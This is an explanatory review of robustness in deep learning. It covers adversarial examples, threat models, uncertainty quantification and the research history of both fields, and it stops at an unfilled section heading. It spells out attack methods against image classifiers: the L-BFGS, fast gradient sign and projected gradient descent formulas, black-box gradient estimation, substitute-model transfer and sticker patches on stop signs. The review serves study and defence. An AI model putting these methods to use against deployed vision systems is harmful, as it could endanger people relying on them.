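# Adversarial learning and uncertainty quantification as responses to robustness concerns in deep learning

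## What robustness means for a deep network

In deep learning, robustness is how well a model maintains its performance under a specified set of changes to its inputs. Deep networks, the many-layered statistical models behind most image-recognition and language software, can score almost perfectly on test data yet fail on inputs that differ from it only slightly or in ways no person would find difficult. Two areas of research address this problem. Adversarial learning sets one optimisation against another. In one common form, a search procedure looks for inputs the model gets wrong, while training adjusts the model to withstand them. Uncertainty quantification estimates how likely each prediction is to be wrong.

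### Scores, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a standard collection of photographs, has 43 labels, 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images. The task is not hard by current standards. In *Leveraging Semantic Embeddings for Safety-Critical Applications* (2019), a fairly small network reached 99.27% accuracy on the test images.

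Software stores a photograph as a list of numbers, x, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. The network passes this list through its layers, each of which combines the numbers using adjustable weights, and produces one score z for each class. A last step, softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With three classes and scores of 5, 2 and 0, softmax gives 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006. The predicted label is the class with the largest number, and engineers commonly read that number as a confidence, here 94.7%. There is little basis for this, since softmax outputs add up to one whatever the picture shows. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) cites warnings about this from papers published between 2016 and 2024. Other research measures and corrects the confidence.

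Training uses a single number, the loss L(θ, x, y), to measure how bad a prediction is, where θ stands for all the weights and y for the correct label. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the softmax output for the correct class. In the example above, the loss is 0.055 if the first class is correct and 3.055 if the second is.

The gradient of the loss gives the slope for each number the loss depends on, meaning how fast the loss rises when that number increases a little. During training, the images are held fixed while an algorithm computes the slopes for the weights and repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss also depends on the image, so the same calculus gives a slope for every pixel value. *Adversarial Robustness*, a set of tutorial slides by Mądry and Kolter, presents training alongside a second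 use of the gradient, in which the weights are held fixed and the gradient helps to find a change to the image that raises the loss. Most attacks on classifiers start from this second use.

### What a test score covers

A test score is meaningful under the assumption that the training and test images are drawn independently from the same probability distribution D over pairs of image and label. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that such a test supports a guarantee about average performance on future data from that distribution. If none of the photographs were taken in fog, the guarantee does not cover foggy images.

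They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the large photograph collection ImageNet, varying only the random seed. On ordinary test images, the copies had a mean accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about a tenth of a percentage point. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, the mean fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation grew to 2.4 points. Nobody could have used the ordinary scores to predict which copies would do better on the pixelated images, because the correlation between a copy's score on clean images and its score on corrupted ones was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

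*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared a wide range of models and found that accuracy on shifted data usually correlates strongly with ordinary test accuracy. This seems to conflict with the earlier result, but the two are compatible because the correlation appears across models of differing quality and doesn't help distinguish models whose test accuracies differ by a tenth of a point. Miller and colleagues also report exceptions, including some artificial corruptions and a tissue-classification dataset. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) tested images of coloured digits, where colour was a misleading clue to the label, and found that the pattern did not hold when the training labels contained errors and the networks fitted those errors exactly. It returned when the researchers removed the errors or stopped training early. A high test score is therefore mild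 evidence of good performance on other data, but does not guarantee it.

Scores on new data can fall even when they correlate with benchmark scores. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) tested leading road-sign systems on the source videos for a benchmark's still images. The systems scored 20 to 30 percentage points lower on the videos than on the still images, using a standard detection metric.

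### Robustness to what

The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) found that "robustness" is ill-defined across the research literature. Policy writing tends to define it broadly. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a robust system as one that continues to operate within safe limits even in unfamiliar settings. This is a reasonable goal, but no one can test it as stated because no one can list all the unfamiliar settings. In *Robust Machine Learning*, a lecture at the Technical University of Munich, Bouniot (2026) similarly objects to defining robustness as correct output on all unseen inputs, because there are too many inputs to cover.

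A claim that a network is robust should specify the changes it covers. A road-sign classifier can be robust to fog up to a certain density, or to stickers that cover a certain area, but robustness to one does not imply robustness to the other. *From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compared a road-sign network trained in the ordinary way with one trained to withstand tiny, deliberately harmful changes to pixel values. The second network's training did not help in the heaviest simulated rain, where it classified 54.0% of signs correctly, compared with 57.9% for the ordinary network.

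Changes also differ in whether an opponent chooses them. Weather, camera shake and poor light occur independently of the classifier, so the natural measure is its average performance. The best-known test of this kind comes from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which uses 15 types of corruption, including fog, snow, motion blur and pixelation, at five levels of severity. An opponent, however, studies the classifier and picks the change that does the most damage. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) expressed this worst case by modifying the ordinary risk, which is the expected loss. In the table, E is the average over images and labels drawn from D. The middle row restates Hendrycks and Dietterich's accuracy-based definition in terms of loss.

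| Risk | Formula | Who picks the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | E[ L(θ, x, y) ] | Nobody: the image is untouched |
| Average-case | E[ L(θ, c(x), y) ], also averaged over corruptions c | Chance, at roughly real-world frequencies |
| Worst-case | E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] | An opponent, from the allowed set S |

The maximum is taken inside the average, so the opponent chooses a new δ for every image. Suppose there are 1,000 allowed sticker layouts, and for each sign exactly one of them flips the label. The classifier would be 99.9% accurate on layouts picked at random, but 0% accurate against an opponent who can find the right layout each time. Mądry and Kolter call the harmful change a needle in a haystack. Tests with random noise will usually miss it, so they reveal little about the worst case. A low worst-case risk, in turn, covers only the changes in S, and fog may lie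 well outside S.

### The size of a change

For images, researchers usually define S by a distance and a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the opponent may make. The two most common distances are L-infinity, which is the largest change to any single value, and L2, which is the ordinary straight-line distance, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

In a picture of four grey pixels, with brightness from 0 to 255, adding 3 to every pixel is a change of size 3 in L-infinity and √(9 + 9 + 9 + 9) = 6 in L2. Adding 5 to only one pixel is a change of size 5 in both. The second change is therefore larger than the first in L-infinity but smaller in L2. With an L-infinity budget of 4, the opponent could make the first change but not the second.

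The gap between the L-infinity and L2 measurements widens with the size of the image. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 values. Raising each by 8, about 3% of the range, is a change of size 8 in L-infinity and roughly 443 in L2.

Both distances approximate a condition that is harder to define, that a person would still see the same sign. The approximation works well for faint changes and badly for others. A sticker covers a small area, but if it turns a white pixel black, the L-infinity distance is close to its maximum. Thick fog is a large change by either measure, yet a driver may still read the sign easily. Mądry and colleagues, who worked with L-infinity, named better measures of perceptual similarity as an important direction for later research.

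The field uses the word "adversarial," which implies an opponent, for three things. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, within stated limits, so that a model gets it wrong. Adversarial training teaches a model using attacked versions of its own training inputs. A generative adversarial network is a pair of networks, a generator and a discriminator, that train against each other so that the generator learns to produce realistic data.

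### Four road signs and two responses

A road-sign classifier may have to classify clean signs, signs in fog, signs with stickers on them, and types of sign that were not in its training data.

Classifying clean images of traffic signs is close to a solved problem. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) trained four standard architectures on German traffic signs and measured accuracies between 96.0% and 99.5%.

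Bad visibility reduces performance much more. In *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (2019), haze, snow and rain each cut the performance of sign detectors, which locate signs in a scene, by at least 48%. The ordinary network of Martínez-Martínez and colleagues, which only had to name the sign, misidentified about four in ten signs in the heaviest rain. Its confidence did not fall as far as its accuracy, leaving an average gap of more than 30 percentage points between the two.

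The stickered sign comes from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017). The researchers computed a pattern of black and white stickers that resembles graffiti and put it on a real stop sign. The classifier returned the wrong label they had chosen for every laboratory image and for 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. In one example, it labelled a stop sign "Speed Limit 45". Classifiers are still vulnerable to such attacks. With adversarial patches on the signs, the four classifiers tested by MohajerAnsari and colleagues scored between 50.4% and 66.9%. These scores probably overstate the classifiers' robustness, because the researchers computed the patches against a different, fixed network and then reused them. An attacker who targeted each classifier directly could expect to do more damage.

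However, an attack that fools a classifier may still fail against a car. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published attacks on four commercial car models, using stickers meant to make a sign undetectable rather than to change its label. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 had no effect, although the attacks that did work could work every time. One likely reason for the failures is that many commercial systems store a detected sign until the car has passed it. An attack that hides the sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the system could detect it.

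The network misclassifies the unknown sign because the correct label is not on its list. CSET gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that receives a picture of a fish and cannot return "fish". Softmax still divides 100% between the two labels, and one of them can get a very large share. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) reports a 2019 proof about networks built from ReLU units, a very common component that passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. The proof shows that multiplying almost any input by a large enough factor brings the network's confidence arbitrarily close to 100%. Far from the training data, the scores grow in proportion to the input, so the gaps between them also grow, and softmax turns a wide gap into near-certainty.

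An engineer with a fragile classifier can try to keep its answers right or try to make it report when they may be wrong. Hendrycks (2021), in *Unsolved ML safety problems*, calls withstanding hazards robustness and identifying them monitoring. The four signs require different things of each approach.

| Sign | Keep the answer right | Report a possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Return the correct label | Give high confidence, and be right about as often as that confidence implies |
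| Fogged | Return the correct label up to a stated density of fog | Lower the confidence as fast as accuracy falls |
| Stickered | Return the correct label under every sticker the budget allows | Give a warning under every sticker that flips the label, including those designed to keep confidence high |
| Unknown | Impossible: the correct label is not on the list | Give low confidence, or an explicit "unknown" |

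Hardening a classifier and having it warn when it is uncertain cannot replace each other. In thick enough fog the image no longer contains the sign, so even a hardened classifier cannot recover the label from it. A warning helps only if someone decides what the car should do in response, whether that is slowing down, handing control to the driver or waiting for a clearer frame. The warning also has to be selective, since a classifier that flagged every sign as uncertain would catch every error but be useless. The stickered sign is the hardest case for both approaches, because an opponent who can search for a change that flips the label can also search for one that does so while keeping the confidence high.

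Researchers define robustness differently. Bouniot counts uncertainty quantification as a probabilistic kind of robustness, alongside the worst-case kind, so a model with good uncertainty estimates is more robust by definition. Under Hendrycks's division, whether such a model is more robust is a question for experiment.

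## Did concern about robustness drive this research?

Adversarial learning and uncertainty quantification can both help with robustness, but researchers did not necessarily develop them for that purpose. The answer differs by method and depends on the reasons researchers gave at the time, the order of events and other plausible explanations for the work. Concerns about robustness and security probably motivated much of the later research on adversarial examples, but they had no visible part in the invention of GANs. The main ideas behind uncertainty quantification are decades older than deep learning's robustness problems.

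### A puzzle about smoothness

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), the paper that named adversarial examples, was a study of what networks learn. The researchers first asked whether single units in an image network stand for recognisable features, such as a particular pen stroke, and found that random combinations of units were just as easy to interpret. They also found that a change too faint for a person to notice could make a network misclassify an image.

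Szegedy and colleagues presented the second finding as the failure of a smoothness assumption that researchers had taken for granted, namely that if a network labels an image correctly, it will also correctly label almost identical images. They wrote that they expected a good network to be "robust to small perturbations", so robustness was part of how they posed the problem. But they named no attacker and described no possible harm. They proposed using adversarial examples as extra training data that might improve ordinary accuracy. They ended with the scientific question of how a network that does so well on new images can fail on images that look the same.

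A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered an explanation for adversarial examples and a faster way to produce them. They also presented adversarial training as a form of regularisation, which stops a model from fitting the quirks of its training data. The benefit they reported in the abstract was a lower error rate on ordinary handwritten digits. Later in the paper, they reported that the trained network also resisted attacks better. They called the vulnerability a flaw that researchers now had an opportunity to fix, but made no argument about security.

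Concern about robustness drove this early work in the sense that both groups wanted to know why a network's answers were unstable, and the second group also wanted to make them stable. Neither group gave danger as a reason. Later researchers worried about the weakness after the 2013 paper reported it.

### Security came first in spam filtering

Other researchers had been studying attacks on classifiers for years, motivated from the start by security. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, call it a misconception that the field began in 2014. They date its first major work to 2004, when Dalvi and others studied linear spam filters, which add up weighted evidence from the words in an email. A few well-chosen changes could get a spam message past such a filter while leaving it readable.

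Spammers were already altering their messages to evade filters. They misspelled words typical of spam and added words typical of legitimate mail. In 2005 they began putting the message inside an attached image, which text filters could not analyze. Filter designers responded with signatures of known spam images and with software that extracts text from images. Spammers then added random noise to the images to defeat that software, and the designers turned to classifiers trained on visual features.

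Research on such contests grew into a field. In 2006 Barreno and others published a classification of attacks on learning systems, and a 2007 workshop covered machine learning in adversarial environments. In 2013, the same year as the paper by Szegedy and colleagues, Biggio and others used gradients to evade classifiers, including neural networks.

The security motive is convincing in this line of work, because real attackers made money and researchers studied attacks that resembled theirs. However, the work on deep networks mostly did not develop from this earlier research. None of the 13 publications that Szegedy and colleagues cite is about spam or security. Biggio and Roli complain that researchers on deep networks later rediscovered phenomena that the older field had already explored.

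### A security motive without a realistic attacker

Over the next few years, security became a common reason for studying adversarial examples in deep networks. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues said their approach offered a security guarantee. By then, according to Biggio and Roli, researchers had posted more than 150 papers on adversarial examples and countermeasures in two years.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, cite 70 papers that treat robustness to restricted changes as a gain in security. Some used strong language, including a claim that adversarial examples "pose a great security danger" to commercial systems. Gilmer and colleagues object to the papers that claimed a security motivation, but they note that the original discovery had "no security motivation attached" and list several later papers that also had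 none.

Gilmer and colleagues found that nearly all the defence papers they surveyed used the same rules. The attacker receives an image drawn at random, may change it by no more than a set amount, ε, and succeeds if the classifier mislabels the changed image. The papers usually justified the limit by saying that the change should be hard to see. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or system whose attackers would have to work under that restriction, and found none.

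They examined the examples that researchers had offered. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Malware authors can rewrite any part of a program as long as it still works. A fraudster who alters a cheque so that a network reads a larger amount still has to get past a bank teller who looks at the image. Other attackers must preserve some of the original content, but their changes can be visible. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match must evade copyright detection while keeping the fight watchable, and their viewers will tolerate obvious cropping.

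Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that an ordinary image will be misclassified. Many defences raise the error rate on ordinary images, which makes this attack easier. If a defence raised that rate from 5% to 13%, an attacker who kept submitting random images would need about 8 attempts on average to find an error, instead of 20.

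As a demonstration, they attacked what was then the leading defence for handwritten digits. They changed only background pixels, by any amount, so that a person could still read every digit. The defended network's accuracy fell to zero. In another test, they drew a randomly oriented line across each image, and it took a median of six attempts to cause an error.

Ian Goodfellow, who worked on the 2013 and 2014 papers about adversarial examples, also co-wrote this critique but dissented from part of it. He argued that the number of errors matters less to an attacker than whether they are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. On this view, designers should weigh ordinary accuracy against accuracy under attack according to how often they expect attackers. In a published comparison, one defence broke even when attackers were present 7.1% of the time. Goodfellow also defended research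 on tiny changes as basic science that might help security later.

The critique is about relevance, but it also bears on why researchers chose this problem. If they had chosen it to meet security needs, it would probably have looked more like real attacks. Convenience explains the choice better. Gilmer and colleagues report that small changes were meant, in the 2014 paper, as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and they observe that rules with a clear score encourage follow-up papers. People who sincerely worry about security may still start with a simplified problem, so the mismatch with real attacks does not show that the stated motive was false. Most likely, concern about security drew researchers to the subject, and the availability of a simple score shaped their work on it.

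### GANs came from generative modelling

The word "adversarial" appears both in this research and in the full name of GANs. Goodfellow, one of the inventors of GANs, co-authored the 2013 paper about six months before the first GAN preprint appeared in June 2014. The earlier work could therefore have influenced GANs, but the preprint contains no sign that it did.

In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) wanted a better way to train generative models, which learn to produce new data resembling their training data. Deep learning had been most successful at classification, and they attributed the slower progress of deep generative models to training that involved probability calculations too hard to carry out exactly. They avoided those calculations by training a generator against an "adversary", the discriminator, which they compared to police trying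 to detect counterfeits.

The rest of the preprint fits that motive. They placed their method among other techniques for training generative models and did not mention adversarial examples or cite the 2013 paper. Their experiments measured how well the generated digits and faces matched real ones, not whether any classifier became more robust.

The version of *Generative Adversarial Nets* published later that year added a paragraph noting that GANs had been "sometimes confused with the related concept" of adversarial examples. It explained that adversarial examples are mainly a tool for analysing how networks behave, not a way to train a generative model. The only connection it drew was a possible problem for GANs. If a network can confidently recognise a class in an image that has none of the features a person would look for, a generator might learn to fool the discriminator without producing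 anything realistic.

The inventors' own account therefore does not support the claim that robustness concerns produced GANs, and the added paragraph counts against it. Researchers later used GANs in work on robustness, but that does not explain why GANs were invented. People may find the claim plausible because the term "adversarial learning" covers both GANs and adversarial training, which makes them look like products of one programme.

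### Uncertainty methods are older than the worry

Forecasters and statisticians developed the basic tools for measuring uncertainty long before deep networks became common. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score for probability forecasts, such as a 70% chance of rain. In 1957 C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that reads printed characters should decline to identify one, given how bad errors are compared with refusals. Chow was studying reliability, but he assumed that the statistics of the characters were known, so his analysis did not deal with unfamiliar inputs.

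Researchers were applying Bayesian methods to neural networks by the early 1990s, motivated by sound inference and model choice. These methods assign a probability to each possible setting of the weights and update those probabilities as data arrive, so the network's predictions come with a measure of uncertainty. In 1992 David MacKay set out a practical version. He listed several benefits, including error bars on the output and a principled way to compare network designs and choose how strongly to regularise them. Radford Neal developed the approach further in his 1995 thesis.

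Deep learning researchers began to connect uncertainty with robustness in the mid-2010s. In an early example from 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tested a radial basis function network, an older type that responds strongly only to inputs near particular points. It misclassified 55.4% of the images of digits altered to fool it, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. They regarded low confidence as the right response to inputs the network did not "understand".

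In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues listed robustness to distribution shift as one of five research problems in AI safety. They wanted systems to perform well in unfamiliar conditions and to recognise when they were in them. Their example was a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings, which does badly on noisy speech yet is often highly confident in its errors. Toner and Acharya (2022), in the CSET data brief *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, describe the 2016 paper as an attempt to turn philosophical concerns about AI into technical problems that researchers could work on.

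In 2019 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hosted a workshop called *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning*. The organisers gave the example of a network trained on handwritten digits that confidently assigns a digit to a picture of a cat. They asked for work on detecting unfamiliar inputs, calibrating confidence, and resisting both adversarial changes and common corruptions. The workshop ran again in 2020 and 2021.

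By then the two subjects had a shared agenda, but the central methods of uncertainty quantification already existed. Robustness concerns gave those methods new tests and new uses. It is harder to say how much of the recent growth these concerns caused, because demand from practical applications could also explain it. A doctor, for example, needs to know how far to trust a diagnosis even when the patient closely resembles those in the training data. The workshop's organisers named medical diagnosis and self-driving cars as applications that need well-calibrated confidence.

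### What counting papers can show

Three studies have counted research on AI safety, and their results depend heavily on how they selected papers. Toner and Acharya used a map that groups publications into clusters by their citations. They looked for clusters in which at least half the papers were about AI and at least 5% contained terms such as "adversarial example", "adversarial learning" or "safe exploration". They then read titles and abstracts to discard clusters on other subjects. Eight clusters remained, and they assigned three of these to robustness.

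| Papers in cluster | Estimated share on robustness | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 4,406 | 96% | Almost entirely attacks and defences involving adversarial examples |
| 967 | 82% | Adversarial examples, tampering with training data, hidden backdoors, and some uses of AI in cybersecurity |
| 781 | 79% | Testing and verifying machine learning systems, with some work on adversarial examples |

The descriptions of these clusters do not mention uncertainty or GANs. The omission of uncertainty means little, because Toner and Acharya did not search for "uncertainty", "calibration" or "out-of-distribution". They also left out "distributional shift", since researchers use the term in many other areas of machine learning.

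The three clusters contained almost no papers before 2014, grew slowly from about 2015 and began growing quickly around 2017. This timing is consistent with growing concern about the weakness reported in 2013, but also with the general expansion of deep learning, and any new topic starts with almost no papers. Toner and Acharya also raise the possibility that the perceived prestige of adversarial examples has led researchers to neglect related problems. Their work on reward learning, in which a system infers what people want, shows that topic is a poor guide to motive, because much of the research they placed in that category seemed to have aims other than safety, such as making robots more responsive to their users.

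Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched three databases for papers published between 1985 and 2019. For adversarial robustness, they searched only for the phrase "adversarial examples", so they counted papers on the subject whatever the reason for writing them. They ran no query for uncertainty. They found strong growth in adversarial robustness and attributed it mainly to near-term applications in fields such as transport and medicine. That is a reasonable guess, but yearly totals cannot test it, and they acknowledge not reading all the papers.

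Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, examined papers more closely. Database searches completed in November 2023 gave them 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential works added 117. After reading, they kept 383 and sorted them into eight types of risk. From most to least common, these were:

1. noise and outliers
2. lack of monitoring
3. system misspecification
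4. lack of control enforcement
5. unsafe exploration
6. adversarial attacks
7. non-stationary distributions, meaning data that change over time
8. undesirable behaviour

Uncertainty has no category of its own, and a well-known method for detecting misclassified and out-of-distribution inputs appears under noise and outliers. Adversarial attacks rank sixth here, although they dominate CSET's robustness clusters. The difference probably comes from how Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh selected papers. They searched for any word beginning with "robust", which brings in many papers on noisy data, and relied mainly on peer-reviewed work.

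They also excluded any paper whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI. This suited their purpose, which was to show how many kinds of problem safety research covers, but it makes the sample useless for testing whether safety concerns caused the research. Safety concerns might prompt 900 of 1,000 papers in one field but only 100 of 1,000 in another, where the rest came from curiosity or competition for higher benchmark scores. If a reviewer kept only the papers with a stated safety motive, every paper in both samples would have one, and the reviewer could not see this difference between the fields without the excluded papers.

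Keeping all the papers would solve only part of the problem. Researchers usually write an introduction after they have chosen a topic, and they may mention safety because reviewers or funders value it. A better test would follow researchers over time, including those who never mention safety, and check whether they changed topics after a publicised failure or a new source of safety funding. It would also need to compare other new topics in deep learning, to separate the effect of safety concerns from the field's overall growth.

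## Adversarial examples: definition, construction and causes

The formal definition of an adversarial example starts from an image x with true label y, a classifier f that labels x correctly, and a budget ε. The altered image x + δ is an adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

1. The change is within the budget: ‖δ‖ ≤ ε in the stated distance.
2. The classifier gets it wrong: f(x + δ) ≠ y.
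3. The true label is still y.

In a targeted attack, f(x + δ) must also equal a specific wrong label that the attacker chose. Researchers often leave the third condition out of the mathematics. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) describes an adversarial example in words as a change that does not alter the true class, but its formula requires only that some input within distance ε of the original change the classifier's output. The omission is usually harmless for faint changes to photographs.

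Networks also get other odd inputs wrong, but most of these are not adversarial examples. Random noise, fog and camera shake don't qualify because nobody has searched for the change that does the most harm. That search makes a large difference. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, yet a network still classified 51% correctly. Deliberate changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Networks also label some images with high confidence even though they look like static to a person. An optimiser can produce such images on purpose, but they have no original image to stay close to and no true label to preserve, so they are more like the unknown road sign than the stickered one.

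### Threat models

A claim that a network resists attack depends on a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a taxonomy of attacks on learning systems and released a new draft for public comment in November (NIST, 2026). The draft concentrates on attacks on AI agents but still sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. The previous edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines these terms for classifiers.

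An attacker may want to make a system unavailable, make it produce wrong outputs, or extract private information from it. Adversarial examples are meant to cause wrong outputs, which is classed as an integrity violation. They are a form of evasion because the attacker alters the inputs to a model that has already been trained. Tampering with the training data is classed separately, as poisoning.

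A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its weights and any defences. Few real attackers know that much, but Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers study this case to test systems against the worst possible opponent. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. If the outputs include confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to an input and measuring how the scores change. If they include only labels, the attacker can start from a misclassified image and search along the boundary between two labels for a point nearer the original. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A grey-box attacker knows part of the system, for example a network's design but not its weights.

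The permitted change depends on the application. An altered program must still run, and altered text must keep its meaning. Methods developed for images often break these rules because the bytes of a program cannot be changed as freely as pixel values.

Two threat models from image classification differ in nearly every respect:

| | Usual image benchmark | Stickers on a stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong label | One chosen label, such as "Speed Limit 45" |
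| Knowledge | Everything | Everything |
| Permitted change | Every pixel, by at most ε | Black and white stickers on the sign |
| Choice of change | Anew for each image | Once, for every view of the sign |

### Three ways to construct one

Szegedy and colleagues chose a wrong label l and looked for the smallest change r that would produce it:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

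Here m is the number of pixel values, and the last condition keeps each of them between black and white. The problem is hard to solve exactly. A label jumps from one class to another, so it gives the search no slope to follow. They therefore replaced the requirement on the label with the loss for label l, which does have a slope:

minimise c‖r‖ + L(θ, x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The constant c sets how heavily the search penalises the size of r. A high c keeps r tiny but may leave the label unchanged, while a low c changes the label but makes r larger than it needs to be. They solved the problem with L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimiser, and adjusted c to find a small change that still produced l. The search succeeded for every image they tried on every network. For 64 photographs altered so that AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled them "ostrich", the average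 change per pixel value was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

The search is slow. Goodfellow and colleagues fixed the budget instead and looked for the change that would raise the loss most. Close to x, the loss is roughly a straight-line function of the pixels, so its rise is about the sum of each pixel's change times its slope. An L-infinity budget limits each pixel separately, and the best choice is to move every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. This is the fast gradient sign method:

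δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Suppose three pixels each have brightness 100, their slopes are 0.2, −0.01 and 0.5, and the budget is 8. The attack changes them to 108, 92 and 108, and the estimated rise in the loss is 8 × (0.2 + 0.01 + 0.5) = 5.68. The second pixel changes as much as the third, although it adds only 0.08 to the total.

The attack needs only one gradient calculation. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, it made a maxout network (whose units output the largest of several weighted sums) misclassify 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Each pixel could change by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues justified this limit by noting that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank, so people can still read the altered digits. Much smaller changes can work on photographs. Changing each value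 by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, altered the label that the network GoogLeNet gave to a photograph.

Projected gradient descent repeats this kind of step and recalculates the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which moves the image to the nearest point inside the budget. For example, if a pixel starts at 100, with a budget of 8 and steps of 2, four upward steps bring it to 108. A fifth would make it 110, so the projection returns it to 108. If the slope at that pixel later changes sign, the pixel can come down again, which cannot happen in a single-step attack. Stevinson and colleagues used 50 steps of ε/4 and restarted the search five times, which took roughly 250 times as much computation as the fast method. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent in 2017 to approximate the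 maximum inside the worst-case risk. The method gives a lower bound on that maximum, since a better search might find a more damaging change.

### Transfer between networks

A change computed to fool one network can also fool another that the attacker has never examined. Szegedy and colleagues tested this in 2013 by splitting the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves. They trained networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, on the first half, and network C, which had the same layer sizes as A, on the second. Then they altered test digits to fool A and gave them to all three networks. The table shows the share that each network misclassified and the size of the alterations, measured as the average change per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

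| Change to the digits | A | B (other layer sizes) | C (other training digits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that fools A, about 0.06 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same change enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise, 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Random noise, 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest changes transferred poorly to C, probably because they only just crossed A's boundary between two labels and C's boundary lay in a slightly different place. Enlarging them made transfer common, while noise of the same size had almost no effect. Transfer also varied by direction. Enlarged changes made for C fooled A on 27% of digits and B on 50%.

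Attackers use transfer when they cannot see inside the target network. They train a substitute network, use full knowledge of it to construct adversarial examples, and submit those examples to the target. Transfer also rules out the simplest explanation of adversarial examples, that each weakness is an accident of one training run. If that were true, there would be no reason for separately trained networks to share weaknesses.

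### Many small changes that add up

The first explanation to gain wide attention was that networks are too close to linear. A linear unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds the products, so changing the input by δ shifts the output by w·δ, where w is the vector of weights. Under an L-infinity budget of ε, the shift is largest when δ = ε · sign(w), because every term in the sum is then as large as the budget allows.

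A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. If every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 8/255, each input can shift the output by only about 0.0003, but an attacker who makes all the contributions add up can shift it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the contributions cancel and the typical shift is √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017. The two changes are the same size in L-infinity and L2, but the attacker's has about 55 times the effect. For weights of a fixed size, the attacker's shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the random shift grows with its square root.

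The best evidence for this account is that linear models are vulnerable too. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. Szegedy and colleagues had to change pixels by an average of 0.062 to make a lightly regularised linear classifier fail on every training digit. Their two-layer networks required about the same change, 0.058 and 0.065, so depth is not the cause. A one-step attack also succeeds on deep networks, which suggests that these networks behave almost linearly near ordinary images. Designers encourage this by using near-linear components such as ReLU units, which are easier to train.

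However, the arithmetic works only because the weights are spread over thousands of inputs, and linearity does not explain why training spreads them that way. Strong regularisation raised the change needed to fool the linear classifier to 0.14, but it also raised the test error from 7.4% to 20%. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a deep network, unlike a linear one, can represent a function that stays flat around each training image. Ordinary training does not require the network to learn such a function.

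### Errors that are close in high dimensions

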